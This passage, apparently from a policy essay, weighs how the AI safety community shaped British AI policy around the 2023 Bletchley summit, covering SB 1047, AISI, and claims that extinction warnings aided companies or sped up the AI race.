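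But SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, is a serious problem for Sunak's theory. It covered only a narrow class of very advanced models, and would have required the largest companies to document and review them. It was about as close to a pure frontier-risk law as anyone had written, yet large parts of the industry fought it hard. Eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, arguing that it could harm California's economy, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. Leaving out social questions did not win over the companies or keep the issue above politics. Many opponents evidently objected to the cost of regulation, whatever its subject.

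Comparing more such cases would help decide between the two theories. Sunak would be right if the same politicians usually resisted narrow proposals less than broad ones. The events of 2026 offer some support for his view, because the Trump administration took an interest in the risks of Anthropic's Mythos once they included a specific danger to computer security. Sunak said in May that "the pendulum has swung back". But the administration may have been responding to stronger evidence of danger, and might have done so whatever the summits had discussed.

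The reaction was milder in Britain. Labour changed AISI's name and dropped bias from its remit, but kept its staff and increased its funding. Three years after Bletchley, Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) treated AISI as the basis of Britain's influence over AI and urged the new government to build on it. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI when he wrote this, so he is not a neutral judge, but he was recommending the institute to a Labour prime minister as a source of growth and diplomatic leverage. That argument would have made little sense if "safety" had become a liability in British politics.

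### Did it help the companies or speed up the race?

Critics have long suspected that warnings of extinction work as advertising. A writer in Undark suggested that AI companies might encourage such warnings to reinforce the idea that their products have enormous potential. He also thought that action against extinction risk would amount to "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost the companies far less than repairing the harm they were already doing. The summit gave the companies status as well as publicity, since their heads sat with national leaders to discuss how to govern the companies. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the disproportionate attention to tech leaders had encouraged officials to treat consumer protection as the enemy of innovation, in remarks that EPIC's *The Guardian* (2023)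 reproduces.

Company heads kept their access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024 he was the guest at a meeting of Starmer's cabinet, where ministers agreed on their commitment to AI, according to the New Statesman (2026). Starmer's ministers would have had good reason to invite him even if the Bletchley summit had never happened, because they were short of money and looking for growth, and he had just won a Nobel Prize and ran Britain's most famous AI laboratory. This weakens the argument a critic could make that advising on AI's dangers helped Hassabis become an adviser on growth.

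The argument about publicity has the same weakness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the excitement and investment, and that fears about existential risk followed. The order of events supports this, since ChatGPT was already famous and Sam Altman had met several national leaders before Sunak announced a summit. The summit can have added only a little to that publicity. Undark's prediction was also partly wrong, since Britain ended up with a testing body that has given the companies bad publicity by exposing serious gaps in their safeguards.

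Landau-Taylor makes the most ambitious version of the charge, arguing that people who warn of superintelligence keep speeding up its arrival because they persuade ambitious people that it is possible and immensely powerful. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by an institute devoted to the danger, and a conference on AI safety helped bring OpenAI's founders together. Landau-Taylor says he asked two leaders of the movement about this in 2013, and both admitted that their campaign might make things worse. He predicts that governments will respond as the entrepreneurs did. He expects the American government to fund AI for military purposes, as it has other powerful inventions, once safety advocates convince it that AI will decide humanity's future.

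His history of the companies is plausible and troubling, but it is mostly about events before 2023. By then the companies were already racing each other, so the history bears on whether the safety community should have existed rather than on how the community affected British policy that year. He also doesn't show that nobody else would have built similar systems a little later. The techniques were widely known, and the commercial rewards were obvious once the first chatbot succeeded.

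The British case is evidence against Landau-Taylor's prediction. When ministers became convinced that frontier AI was dangerous, they shifted the Taskforce's money from British capability towards safety research and did not start a national project to build superintelligence. Britain may have been too poor to try, so the American record is a better test. The AI Now Institute notes that Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 recast a programme of public computing for researchers as a matter of national competitiveness, and that his national security adviser wanted more investment to stay ahead of China. This somewhat resembles what Landau-Taylor expected, but rivalry with China would have pushed Washington in that direction even without warnings of extinction.

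Two kinds of evidence could strengthen the claim that Bletchley sped up the AI race. Investors' records from late 2023 might show that the summit influenced how much they invested in the leading companies. Government papers might show officials using the safety community's arguments about the power of AI as reasons to build it faster. Without either, the claim is a guess, and any effect was probably very small compared with that of ChatGPT's commercial success.

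### Credit and blame by the same test

The same counterfactual test applies to harms as to benefits, so the safety community's share of the blame for a harm is also roughly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the harm would have happened without the community's input. If the whole frontier-risk turn would have happened anyway, the community deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

This makes some popular combinations of views hard to defend. Critics who say effective altruists captured British policy can blame them for its harms, but must also credit them with much of what AISI has found. Advocates can't tell donors that the community won a great victory at Bletchley if they also say ministers would have acted anyway.

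But *p* can differ between results. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the safety community there was a 90% chance that Britain would have no frontier AI law by 2026, and a 20% chance that a British testing body would be studying loss of control by November 2023. The community would then bear only about 10% of the responsibility for the lack of a law, but deserve about 80% of the credit for the research. Such a gap is legitimate if separate evidence supports each figure, but a biased advocate would also produce one.

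The charge of distraction is most closely tied to the community's likely influence, because both concern the decision to make frontier AI the main subject. If safety advocates brought about that decision, they are also partly responsible for what the narrow agenda left out, including the working conditions and discrimination that the TUC and its allies wanted to discuss. Their responsibility for the guest list is less clear, since a government courting investors might have given trade unions a minor role at any AI summit. They are less to blame for the companies' influence, which also grew in countries with few safety advocates, and for the American reaction, which had its own causes.
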